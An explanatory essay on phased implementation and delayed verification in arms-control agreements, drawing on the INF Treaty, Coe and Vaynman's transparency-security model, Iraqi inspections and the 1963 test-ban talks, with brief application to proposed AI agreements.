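# Phased Implementation and Delayed Verification in Arms-Control Agreements

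## How arms-control agreements are carried out and checked

In an arms-control agreement, states, usually rivals, accept limits on the weapons they hold, build or test. Under phased implementation, they carry out their obligations in agreed stages. Under delayed verification, they check compliance at an agreed time after the relevant act or declaration. Negotiators have used both for nuclear and chemical weapons, and researchers have more recently proposed both for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI).

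The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties written for the US Congress, defines arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Disarmament is the complete elimination of some military capability, and nonproliferation is the effort to keep weapons from spreading to new states. Many of the same methods are used to check all three.

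The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (the INF Treaty) combined most of those methods. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and it took effect in June 1988. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) write in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that by April 2026 the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals had also expired, with nothing to replace it.

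### Declarations, inspections and satellites

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying. Monitoring is only the collection of that information, by instruments or people. The distinction matters for timing because analysis can come long after collection. A camera records a truck as it leaves a factory, but someone may not review the footage, compare it with other evidence and decide what it means until the next morning or the next year.

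*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses "Prover" for the state showing that it complies and "Verifier" for the state or body checking it. These terms also fit older treaties. Most parties to an agreement are both Prover and Verifier. The Verifier can also be an international organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

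Checking usually begins with a declaration, a state's formal statement of the weapons, materials, sites or activities that an agreement covers. Under the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987), the United States and the Soviet Union listed the missiles, launchers and associated equipment they held on November 1, 1987. They had to update the list within 30 days after the treaty took effect. They then reported changes every six months, within 30 days after each six-month period ended.

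Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that even a false declaration helps the Verifier, because it forces the liar to give details. If Russia had to declare only its national total of intercontinental missiles, the Verifier would need to know about many of its missile sites to expose a false total. If Russia had to declare the number at each base, a visit to a single base could be enough. Liars also contradict themselves, as in Baker's example of Syria. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the intended use as acid filtration. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

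On-site inspections test the declaration against what is actually there. The INF Treaty had several kinds:

- Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors could visit declared bases and support sites and count what they found against the list.
- Inspectors attended the destruction of the missiles, and could visit closed bases to confirm that they had closed.
- For 13 years each side had a yearly quota of further inspections, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10 (185 in all, if a side used every one).
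- Each side could keep a permanent watch on the gates of one factory in the other's country: Votkinsk for the Americans, and a plant at Magna, Utah, for the Soviets.

Most inspection work is low-tech. Baker describes inspectors looking, counting, and measuring with tape measures, and occasionally using X-ray scanners. Short notice makes it harder to clear away evidence before they arrive. Some agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, also provide for challenge inspections at sites outside the routine schedule where another party suspects a violation. The host may have the right to cover unrelated equipment with shrouds or switch off certain computers, which negotiators call managed access.

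National technical means are the satellites, radars, seismic sensors and other intelligence tools that a state can use without the other side's help. For years the superpowers relied only on these to check each other's compliance. Before the 1963 test-ban treaty, they discussed banning all nuclear tests but, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Neither that treaty nor their 1972 agreements on missile defences and long-range missile launchers provided for inspections.

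Satellites cannot see through roofs, so the INF Treaty included a provision for opening them. For up to three years, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a base for longer-range mobile missiles, which the treaty did not ban. The host had six hours to open the roofs and move the missiles into the open, and it had to leave them on view until twelve hours after the request.

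None of these methods is sufficient alone. The IAEA's older system concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and according to Baker it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, most alarmingly in Iraq. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type (nonproliferation, US-Russian arms limits and test bans). That is encouraging, but there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating for those systems to catch, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record.

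### An invented case: 500 missiles on each side

Two states, A and B, own 500 missiles each and agree to scrap all of them over five years, each scrapping 100 a year. On December 31 of each year, each state hands over a sealed file recording which missiles it scrapped, when and where. Inspectors open the files six months later, on June 30, and compare them with the remains in the scrapyard.

Scrapping 100 missiles a year is phased implementation, and waiting six months to open the files is delayed verification. A and B could have chosen either one without the other. They could phase the cuts without delaying verification by having inspectors present each time they scrap 100 missiles, or they could scrap all 500 in the first year and open the files six months later, which would delay only the verification.

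The INF Treaty phased its reductions, mostly without delaying verification. Each side had 18 months to eliminate its shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres) and three years to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles in two phases. By the end of the first phase, at 29 months, each side could keep only enough intermediate-range missiles to carry 200 warheads. Inspectors attended the eliminations as they happened.

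Now suppose that A cheats from the first day, hiding its real missiles in a depot and scrapping dummies. Suppose also that B scraps its own at a steady pace, and that the inspectors spot the fraud as soon as they have the chance. The time between the start of a violation and the moment the other side knows of it is the detection lag, and it comes out like this:

| Design | Detection lag | Missiles B has left when it finds out |
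|---|---|---|
| Yearly steps, files opened after six months | 18 months | 350 |
| Everything in one year, files opened after six months | 18 months | 0 |
| Yearly steps, inspectors present at each scrapping | Days | Nearly 500 |

A still has all 500 in every row. The lag in the top row is 18 months rather than six because A began cheating in January, and the file covering that month does not exist until December. Long steps can therefore add to the lag if the paperwork comes only at the end of each step. The steps don't help B find out sooner, but they limit how much B has given up by the time it finds out, which is the whole difference between the top two rows.

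### Four moments, and the gaps between them

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues set out four moments that matter in a complex verification scheme:

1. The Prover carries out the rule.
2. The Prover commits to a claim about what it did.
3. The Verifier is able to check the claim.
4. Enforcement follows, if the check shows that it is needed.

In AI agreements, some of the gaps are technical, because checking large numbers of computations while they run may not be feasible. Others are political, such as when both states prefer to check at a special site rather than on the Prover's own machines. The same sequence works for scrapped missiles. States A and B carry out the rule from January to December, commit to a claim on December 31, and check it the following June 30. Any response comes after the check.

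Under phased implementation, A and B carry out the agreement over five years instead of one, going through the whole sequence five times. Delayed verification lengthens the time between a party's claim that it has complied and the check of that claim.

A delay can also come earlier, between an action and the report of it. Under the INF Treaty, a state could take up to 25 days to move a missile from one permitted site to another, and had to notify the other side no later than 48 hours after the move was complete. The other side might therefore receive no notice until 27 days after the move began. The notice had to list the missile's positions during the move, at intervals of no more than four days. One plausible reason for the delay is that announcing a route in advance would show an enemy where to aim.

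Detecting a violation is useful only to a state that can then act on it. Neither design choice affects the wait between the check and enforcement, which can last years. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty during Barack Obama's second term, which ended in January 2017. It withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, after what the Congressional Research Service describes as years of trying to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia made accusations of its own, and the joint commission responsible for settling such disputes did not resolve either country's claims.

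### Delays that nobody agreed to

Both sides accept the length of an agreed delay beforehand and, in a treaty between equals, both benefit from it. The 48 hours in the INF Treaty are an example. Several other things can also make a Verifier wait, but those delays mean something quite different.

Obstruction is an act by the Prover that prevents a check the Verifier is entitled to make. The INF Treaty prohibited interference with the other side's national technical means and concealment that would impede them. Jamming a satellite would be interference, and draping nets over mobile missiles could be concealment. The treaty still allowed a state to shelter its missiles within a deployment area as part of normal training and maintenance. Open refusal has much the same effect as obstruction but is not secret. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START,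 the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Such a suspension has no agreed end date.

Bureaucratic delay serves no such purpose. If the inspectors of A and B open the files on June 30 and take until September to read them, the extra months are inconvenient and perhaps dangerous, but no one has hidden anything. Ratification, the domestic approval that a treaty needs before it binds a state, can take even longer. Washington and Moscow signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991, but it didn't take effect until late 1994. They signed START II in 1993, but it never took effect, so neither country was bound by its limits or could violate them.

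A state may also miss a deadline. If B promises to scrap 100 missiles in a year but scraps 80 and reports 80, it has broken its promise, but its report is true and A knows how many missiles B has scrapped. The delay is in the scrapping, not the checking. It would be much worse for B to scrap 80 and report 100.

For a while all of these can look the same to the Verifier, who has no information yet. The agreed date separates them. Before June 30, B cannot infer anything from A's file still being sealed. If it is still sealed in July, B has grounds to demand an explanation, even if the cause turns out to be an understaffed office. The drawback is that until June 30 a cheating A can look the same on paper as an honest one. B's satellites keep working during those six months, so a ban on concealment is more valuable when the records come late.

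Harack and colleagues observe that the Verifier generally wants a short delay before verification, to limit the time the Prover could spend out of compliance, while the Prover may prefer a longer one because proof of compliance can also expose military secrets. They add that both sides might want short delays, since quick rounds of checking can make cooperation more robust. UNIDIR judges any verification system by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act.

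In any agreement built this way, a delay that reassures one side can leave the other unprotected. Whether it does so for A and B depends on what A could do with 150 more missiles than B, and on whether B could still stop A with the 350 it has left.

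## Why states fear both cheating and inspection

A state considering an arms-control agreement may fear that its rival will cheat. It may also fear inspection, because inspectors who come to count missiles may notice that its ammunition stores are nearly empty. Even if nobody cheats or spies, the cuts themselves may suddenly leave one state much weaker than its rival. These three fears usually occur together, but each can occur alone, and they call for different remedies.

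After the First World War, the victors limited Germany's forces and sent inspectors to supervise them. Britain scrapped no weapons under those terms and admitted no inspectors, so it had no reason to fear that they would leave it weaker or exposed. But Germany could still cheat. As the Allies withdrew their supervision in the 1920s, British officials worried about whether they could detect cheating, according to the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

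Iraq in the late 1990s shows the fear of exposure. It had no forbidden weapons left to give up, and the United States had not promised any cuts, so Iraq had no American cheating to fear. Saddam Hussein's government blocked inspectors anyway, very likely because it feared what they would learn about his bodyguards.

A clean historical case of the fear of losing power is harder to find, so this example again uses the invented states A and B, with 500 missiles each. Inspectors watch every missile being scrapped, and neither state has secrets worth stealing. B's missiles are easier to dismantle, so the schedule has B scrap 300 in the first year while A scraps 50. On December 31, A has 450 missiles and B has 200. Neither has cheated, but B must rely on A to choose to catch up the next year. The nearest real example is the American proposal of 1964 to freeze both superpowers' missile and bomber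 forces at their current size. The Soviet Union had fewer weapons, so a freeze would have kept it behind, however good the inspections were. It also objected to the inspections. The usual remedy for this problem is smaller, matched steps.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arms races are expensive and often leave both sides about where they started. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of global output, and ask why states don't negotiate the same result and save the money. The usual answer is that they fear cheating, but this is incomplete because a state can show that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect. A full explanation must also account for why states so often refuse inspection.

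Their model has two states. The Prover might arm in secret, and the Verifier might watch it. They repeatedly divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. Each round goes like this:

1. The Verifier either offers the Prover a share or takes some costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. Costly action ends the game.
2. The Prover opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
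3. If the Prover has accepted, it decides whether to invest in arms. The investment costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, both states know at once, and the Prover can demand a bigger share from then on.
4. If the investment fails, the Verifier may still get a warning that the Prover tried. A warning is more likely if the Prover is open, and there are no false alarms.

Opening up to inspection may show the Verifier where to aim, whom to bribe or how few shells the Prover has. The whole argument depends on this side effect, which can improve the Verifier's prospects in a conflict.

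Without a deal, the Prover arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix that it stays closed to avoid giving the other state an advantage. It isn't trying to hide the arming, since in the model both states know it will arm.

In a deal, the Verifier offers the Prover a larger share and the Prover promises not to arm. In an invented example that shows when the promise holds, the whole dispute is worth 1,000. If the two states fight now, the Verifier gets 600, the Prover gets 300, and the fight destroys the other 100. If the Prover succeeds in arming before a fight, it gets 600 instead of 300. Each attempt to arm costs 2 and has a 1-in-10 chance of success.

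Peace saves the 100 that a fight would destroy, so 100 is the most the Verifier can offer as a reward for good behaviour. An attempt to arm brings the Prover an extra 300 one time in ten, less the cost of 2, for an average gain of 28. Against that, the Prover loses the reward if the attempt succeeds (because the new weapons are then obvious) or if it fails and the Verifier notices. If t is the chance of noticing, and we ignore the small discount for waiting a round, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

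100 × (0.1 + 0.9t) ≥ 28

The Verifier therefore needs at least a 20% chance of catching a failed attempt each round. If arming brought an extra 600 instead of 300, it would need about 53%. The general condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the reward, τ the chance of detection, λ the chance that the attempt succeeds, and k the cost of the attempt. W is what the Prover would get from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the Verifier catches and punishes it, and δ is the discount for waiting.

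If spies and satellites already give the Verifier the 20% it needs, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise the Prover has to let inspectors in. If inspections had no side effect, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the two states could keep adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

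Because of this side effect, an open deal will hold only if the Verifier gets at least as much as it could by attacking with what it has learned, and the Prover gets at least as much as it could by barring inspectors and arming openly. With the numbers above, arming openly is worth 328 to the Prover (a 1-in-10 chance of 600 and a 9-in-10 chance of 300, less 2), which leaves about 672 for the Verifier. If inspections raise the Verifier's prospects in a fight from 600 to 650, a deal is still possible, provided that the inspections are good enough at catching cheats. If inspections raise those prospects to 700, the two states' minimum demands add up to more than 1,000, and no division can satisfy both.

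The Verifier needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but the Prover can accept only as much as is safe for it. If the Verifier's minimum is higher than the Prover's maximum, no amount of inspection will satisfy both states, even though both would be better off with a deal. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which a state must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that an adversary gains a military advantage.

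Two simplifications limit the model. A deal in the model means not acquiring new weapons, rather than scrapping existing ones, so it is of little use for the year in which one of A and B has 450 missiles and the other 200. The model also assumes that the Verifier loses its advantage as soon as the Prover stops admitting inspectors. That may be roughly right for the position of a truck-mounted missile, but the floor plan of a bunker stays useful for years. The ceiling is lower than the model suggests where secrets last.

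### Battleships and empty cupboards

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman think the trade-off explains the difference.

The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 provided for no inspections. They hardly needed any, since a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. A shipyard might add a little tonnage undetected, but the Admiralty didn't think a small excess would matter much.

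Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and countries with conscription could quickly enlarge their armies. France wanted inspections before it would agree to limits. Britain refused them, partly because they would reveal its shortages. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". He was worried about France, Britain's friend, finding out. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack under the Locarno treaty, and inspectors would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth. The United States didn't want Japan to learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

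Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections of armies and air forces could have worked because they had already worked in Germany, as even the French admitted. Keiger (2006) rates the German inspections much lower. He compares them with those in Iraq in the 1990s and finds that both groups of inspectors lacked intelligence sources of their own, which made them easier to defy, and that both operations lasted barely seven years. If he is right, detecting cheating would have required more inspection than Coe and Vaynman suppose. A deal would then have been even less likely, and the British secrets would not have been the only obstacle.

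### Iraq, 1991–2003

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 put the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association explains. Iraq had to declare everything and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors thought necessary, and the Security Council tied lifting economic sanctions to Iraq's compliance. The inspectors came from the IAEA and a new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM).

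Iraq declared some of its weapons in 1991 and secretly destroyed much of the rest without inspectors present. An empty bunker looks the same whether its contents were destroyed or moved, so Iraq could no longer prove that the weapons were gone, even when it told the truth. It also hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law defected and the inspectors learned what they had missed.

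By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once the sanctions ended, and it continued to obstruct inspectors. Gregory Koblentz, on whose work Coe and Vaynman rely here, argues that Saddam was by then protecting his regime and his life. Inspectors wanted to search the Special Security Office's buildings and question its staff because it was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The palaces where he lived were also big enough to hide weapons work.

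Saddam had reason to fear inspection. The United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to the palaces, the security office and similar places. Koblentz finds no evidence for the popular theory that Saddam was bluffing about his weapons to frighten Iran.

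Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts pointed out the other possible motive. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*, published while Washington was considering an invasion, said that more than seven years of Iraqi "tricks and obfuscations" were all intended to protect weapons programmes. American intelligence agencies reached much the same conclusion in 2002 with very little direct evidence, reasoning that they shouldn't expect to find any because Iraq was good at hiding things.

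The inspectors left Iraq in 1998. They returned in late 2002 and left for the last time in March 2003, and the invasion began on March 19 (Agnew, *Iraqi Weapons Inspections*, 2007). Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, which had free access to the country, concluded that Iraq had neither the weapons nor any active programme to make them.

Coe and Vaynman go too far in claiming that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have let inspectors go anywhere and there would have been no war. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, points to another reason for holding back. New admissions made sanctions less likely to end because they proved that Iraq had lied, but continued denial also kept sanctions in place. The leadership also struggled to control its subordinates. Such a government might have stalled even if its leader had felt safe. Koblentz's explanation also fits the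 late 1990s much better than the years before 1995, when Iraq really was hiding weapons programmes. Still, the evidence about which sites Iraq blocked is hard to explain any other way.

### The superpowers

A 1951 CIA estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but put more American secrets at risk. It recommended keeping inspectors away from technical data, partly so that they wouldn't learn in an early phase what the plan reserved for a later one. In 1959 the Soviet Union proposed to the UN that disarmament proceed in stages, with inspection increasing as disarmament advanced. Inspection would therefore be most extensive at the end, when the fewest targets remained.

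In the failed freeze talks of 1964, the United States asked for extensive inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. American officials had meanwhile privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in some of their own factories. Yet in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, which let each side count the other's silos and submarines.

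*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a slightly different account. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but it had trouble telling the civilian programme from the military one because both used the same rockets and launch sites. By 1971 the military missiles were in hardened silos, while the civilian rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. On this account, the Soviet programmes had changed more than American monitoring had. Both changes probably made the programmes easier to tell apart.

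The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites weren't enough to verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. As agreement came closer, American officials realised that the same rule would apply to them. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory where Kellogg's made the breakfast cereal. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether.

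Soviet leaders were becoming more willing to accept inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power much.

One Soviet factory built both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. The Americans devised a factory-gate X-ray scanner that measured the second stage inside its closed canister, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without seeing how it worked.

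Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The settings are therefore important, but we can't infer from this figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, because fear of inspection was never the only obstacle to agreement between these rivals.

### Weapons that are part of everything else

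Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why it was safe to let inspectors into nuclear power stations but so hard to let them near satellites. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. The Verifier has to look more closely when military use is hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more about the rest of the state's armed forces and economy when the technology is highly integrated.

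They apply this to 24 technologies. Some changed character over time, which gives 29 episodes. These four show the range:

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Highly integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Production of nuclear material | No | No | Limits with intrusive inspections |
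| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspectors |
| Spacecraft since about 1970 | No | Yes | No limits on anti-satellite weapons |

Nuclear material is a difficult case for the Verifier, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or the core of a bomb. But nuclear plants are usually separate from other activity, and even full access to one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

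Both fears are much worse with spacecraft. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. By then both countries were using satellites for navigation, targeting and spying, and a close inspection could have revealed much about those uses. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

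Vaynman and Volpe call this combination, hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the "dead zone". They also place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology there. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement that covers any of these, and it has severe verification problems. The pattern is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe made the classifications themselves, and states have other reasons not to limit things they find useful. Those other reasons probably explain the absence of limits on motor vehicles better than inspection problems do.

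They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, since any sign of military purpose would be hidden in the software. An article in War on the Rocks is slightly more hopeful about the chips and data centres used to train AI models. These are large and visible and use a lot of power, which helps the Verifier, but the same machines may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

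### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests for years. An informal pause in testing had lasted from 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), doubts about verification troubled the talks throughout that period, but so did domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to look better than the other in public.

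Underground tests were the difficulty because seismometers could detect the shock but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake. The West therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviets offered three inspections a year in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20. They withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Time also reported that the West later asked for at least twelve inspections a year in Russia and a worldwide network of 180 control posts, 19 of them on Russian territory.

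The two sides then moved closer on the number of inspections. In late October 1962 Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, asked an American negotiator whether the United States could accept two or three, according to the negotiator's account in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but the Soviets wouldn't go above three.

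How much four more inspections would have helped depends on how many secret tests there were. Suppose, for illustration, that seismometers record 20 suspicious tremors a year, and that inspectors choose among them at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site. If one of the 20 was a secret test, three inspections have a 15% chance of finding it and seven have a 35% chance. If five were tests, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven. A government that feared a single test might reject both numbers, while one that feared only a long series might accept three. War on the Rocks is therefore right to call each number a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept.

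The Soviet fear of exposure seems to have been real. According to a 1963 US government paper cited by Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders mainly worried that inspectors on their territory would identify more targets for a nuclear strike. The paper also suggested that they disliked having any authority on their soil that they didn't control.

But it is hard to name a secret that a fourth inspection would have exposed and the first three would not. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued in March 1963 that the Soviets had in effect accepted that three visits wouldn't hurt them. The American minimum of seven wasn't firm either. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told the president that officials had considered falling back to five or six, but that there was no sign Moscow would accept that either. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*,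 he also raised the possibility that the Soviet Union didn't want a test ban just then.

In July, Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15, and the three governments signed the treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections. They reached a closed deal, as the model predicts when inspections are the main obstacle. The model is much weaker at explaining why they couldn't settle on five inspections.

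### Objections

An inspection may reveal little about a base that a rival's satellites have already photographed. This applies to many Soviet sites after 1960, and it makes the fear of inspectors at the scene of a tremor look exaggerated. The model can account for this because it is based on how much inspection adds to what the Verifier already knows. But satellites miss some things, such as the routines of the guards inside Saddam's palaces. A state also rarely knows exactly what its enemies have found out, so it may go on protecting secrets it has already lost.

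Narrower inspections are a more promising answer. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article that builds on Coe and Vaynman's work, distinguishes two kinds of exposure. Some exposure is unavoidable because inspectors need the secret itself to verify compliance. To check that there are no missiles at a base, for example, they have to know where the base is. In other cases inspectors pick up information they don't need, and a well-designed instrument can keep it from them, as the X-ray scanner for the INF Treaty did. For nuclear warheads, researchers are working on information barriers, which remove sensitive details from a measurement, and on methods of confirming that two objects are the same without revealing what either looks like.

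The host has to be able to check that the instrument collects only what the two sides agreed, so the Verifier may have to explain how its equipment works. Disputes can still arise, as when the Soviets later complained that the scanner was taking images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. War on the Rocks adds that a rival can store harmless-looking data and analyse it years later with better tools. A neutral Verifier is another way to keep secrets from a rival, but the CIA infiltrated UNSCOM, which was supposed to be neutral. Sealed declarations, which the Prover opens a part at a time, limit how much can leak at any moment.

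States may also complain about spying because they don't want the agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that discussing verification makes sense only if rivals are open to some deal. Offers of inspection can be insincere too. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad. Even a government that sincerely believes inspections are dangerous may have been told so by generals who have something embarrassing to hide.

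One way to test whether a state objects to inspection because of what it would expose is to reduce the exposure and see whether the objection shrinks. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which put no inspectors on Soviet soil, so it didn't object to all inspection. During the INF talks it went further and offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, although the Americans had asked only to station them at the gates. The offer was probably partly a bluff, but the Americans then had to explain why they wanted less inspection than the Soviets did, which was unfamiliar for them.

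## Phased implementation: dividing a commitment into steps

Small, matched steps help a state that fears falling behind its rival, and also one that fears its rival will cheat. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the modern theory of arms control, explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays first risks paying alone. If they divide the million into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment, and either can stop as soon as the other does.

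Applied to weapons, the argument has four premises:

1. A state that cheats on a small step gains only a small advantage.
2. Its rival discovers the cheating before taking many more steps.
3. The rival can then withhold its next step, which the cheater would rather have had.
4. A state that completes a step gives some evidence that it means to complete the rest.

Dividing a commitment into small steps limits what a state can gain by cheating on any one step, but not what it can gain by understating its arsenal at the start. If state A declares 1,000 missiles but owns 1,300, the hidden 300 are an advantage from the first day, however small the steps are. Small steps still help its rival, state B, which will have scrapped fewer missiles by the time it finds the hidden ones. But they can't replace a check of the original declaration, which is why inspectors under the INF Treaty began by counting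 what each side had.

Economists later worked out how a completed step can be evidence of good faith. Joel Watson, in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), modelled two partners who don't know each other's intentions. They begin with low stakes and raise them, so an early betrayal does little harm. But a very small step is weak evidence because, as Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), a gesture reassures a rival only if an untrustworthy state would have hesitated to make it.

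Suppose B thinks A is as likely to be a cheat as to be honest, and that an honest A always completes a step. If a cheat would complete a small step 90% of the time, seeing A complete one raises B's confidence that A is honest from 50% to only 53%. Seeing five in a row raises it to 63%. If a cheat would complete a large step only 30% of the time, seeing A complete one raises B's confidence from 50% to 77%. A step small enough to be safe may therefore be too small to convince B that A is honest.

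### How large a step can be

In this invented example, states A and B own 1,000 missiles each. Their agreement is worth v per period to each of them, in money saved and danger avoided, for as long as it lasts. A state that cheats on a step by secretly keeping missiles it should have scrapped gains g. The other state finds out one period later and ends the agreement for good. Both states care less about the future than the present, so a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth d today, where d is less than 1.

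A state that always complies gets v now, dv in the next period, d²v in the one after, and so on, which adds up to v/(1 − d). A cheat gets v + g now and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

g ≤ v × d/(1 − d)

If v is 20 and d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 180. If each hidden missile is worth 1 to the cheat, a step of up to 180 missiles is safe. A single step of 1,000 isn't, because the cheat would gain 1,000 and lose only 180.

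Six equal steps would be just enough. Ten steps of 100 leave a margin for error, since they remain safe even if v falls to a little over 11 or d falls to about 0.83. An impatient leader, such as one who expects to lose office soon, might have a d of 0.5. In that case no step of more than 20 missiles is safe, and the same cuts need 50 steps.

The formula measures A's temptation to cheat, but not B's loss if A does. A may misjudge its own interests, or its generals may cheat without telling the government. B might then be 180 missiles behind, and it has to judge separately whether it could tolerate that gap. The formula also assumes that B discovers cheating after one period. If discovery takes longer, A can cheat on several steps before B reacts, so each step has to be smaller.

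### When the benefits stop

The calculation also assumes that the benefits of the agreement never end. Suppose that A and B scrap 100 missiles in each of ten periods and that the benefits stop with the tenth step, perhaps because the treaty expires and both are free to rearm. In the tenth period, a state that cheats gains 100 and loses no future benefits, so both will cheat. When both cheat, neither gains on the other, and the tenth step is worth nothing to them. Both can foresee this in the ninth period, so they have nothing to lose by cheating then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so both states cheat from the first step, however small the steps are.

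This conclusion is too pessimistic as a prediction. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a little uncertainty can sustain cooperation until near the end. If A thinks there is even a small chance that B will cooperate as long as A does, A may find it worthwhile to keep cooperating for most of the schedule.

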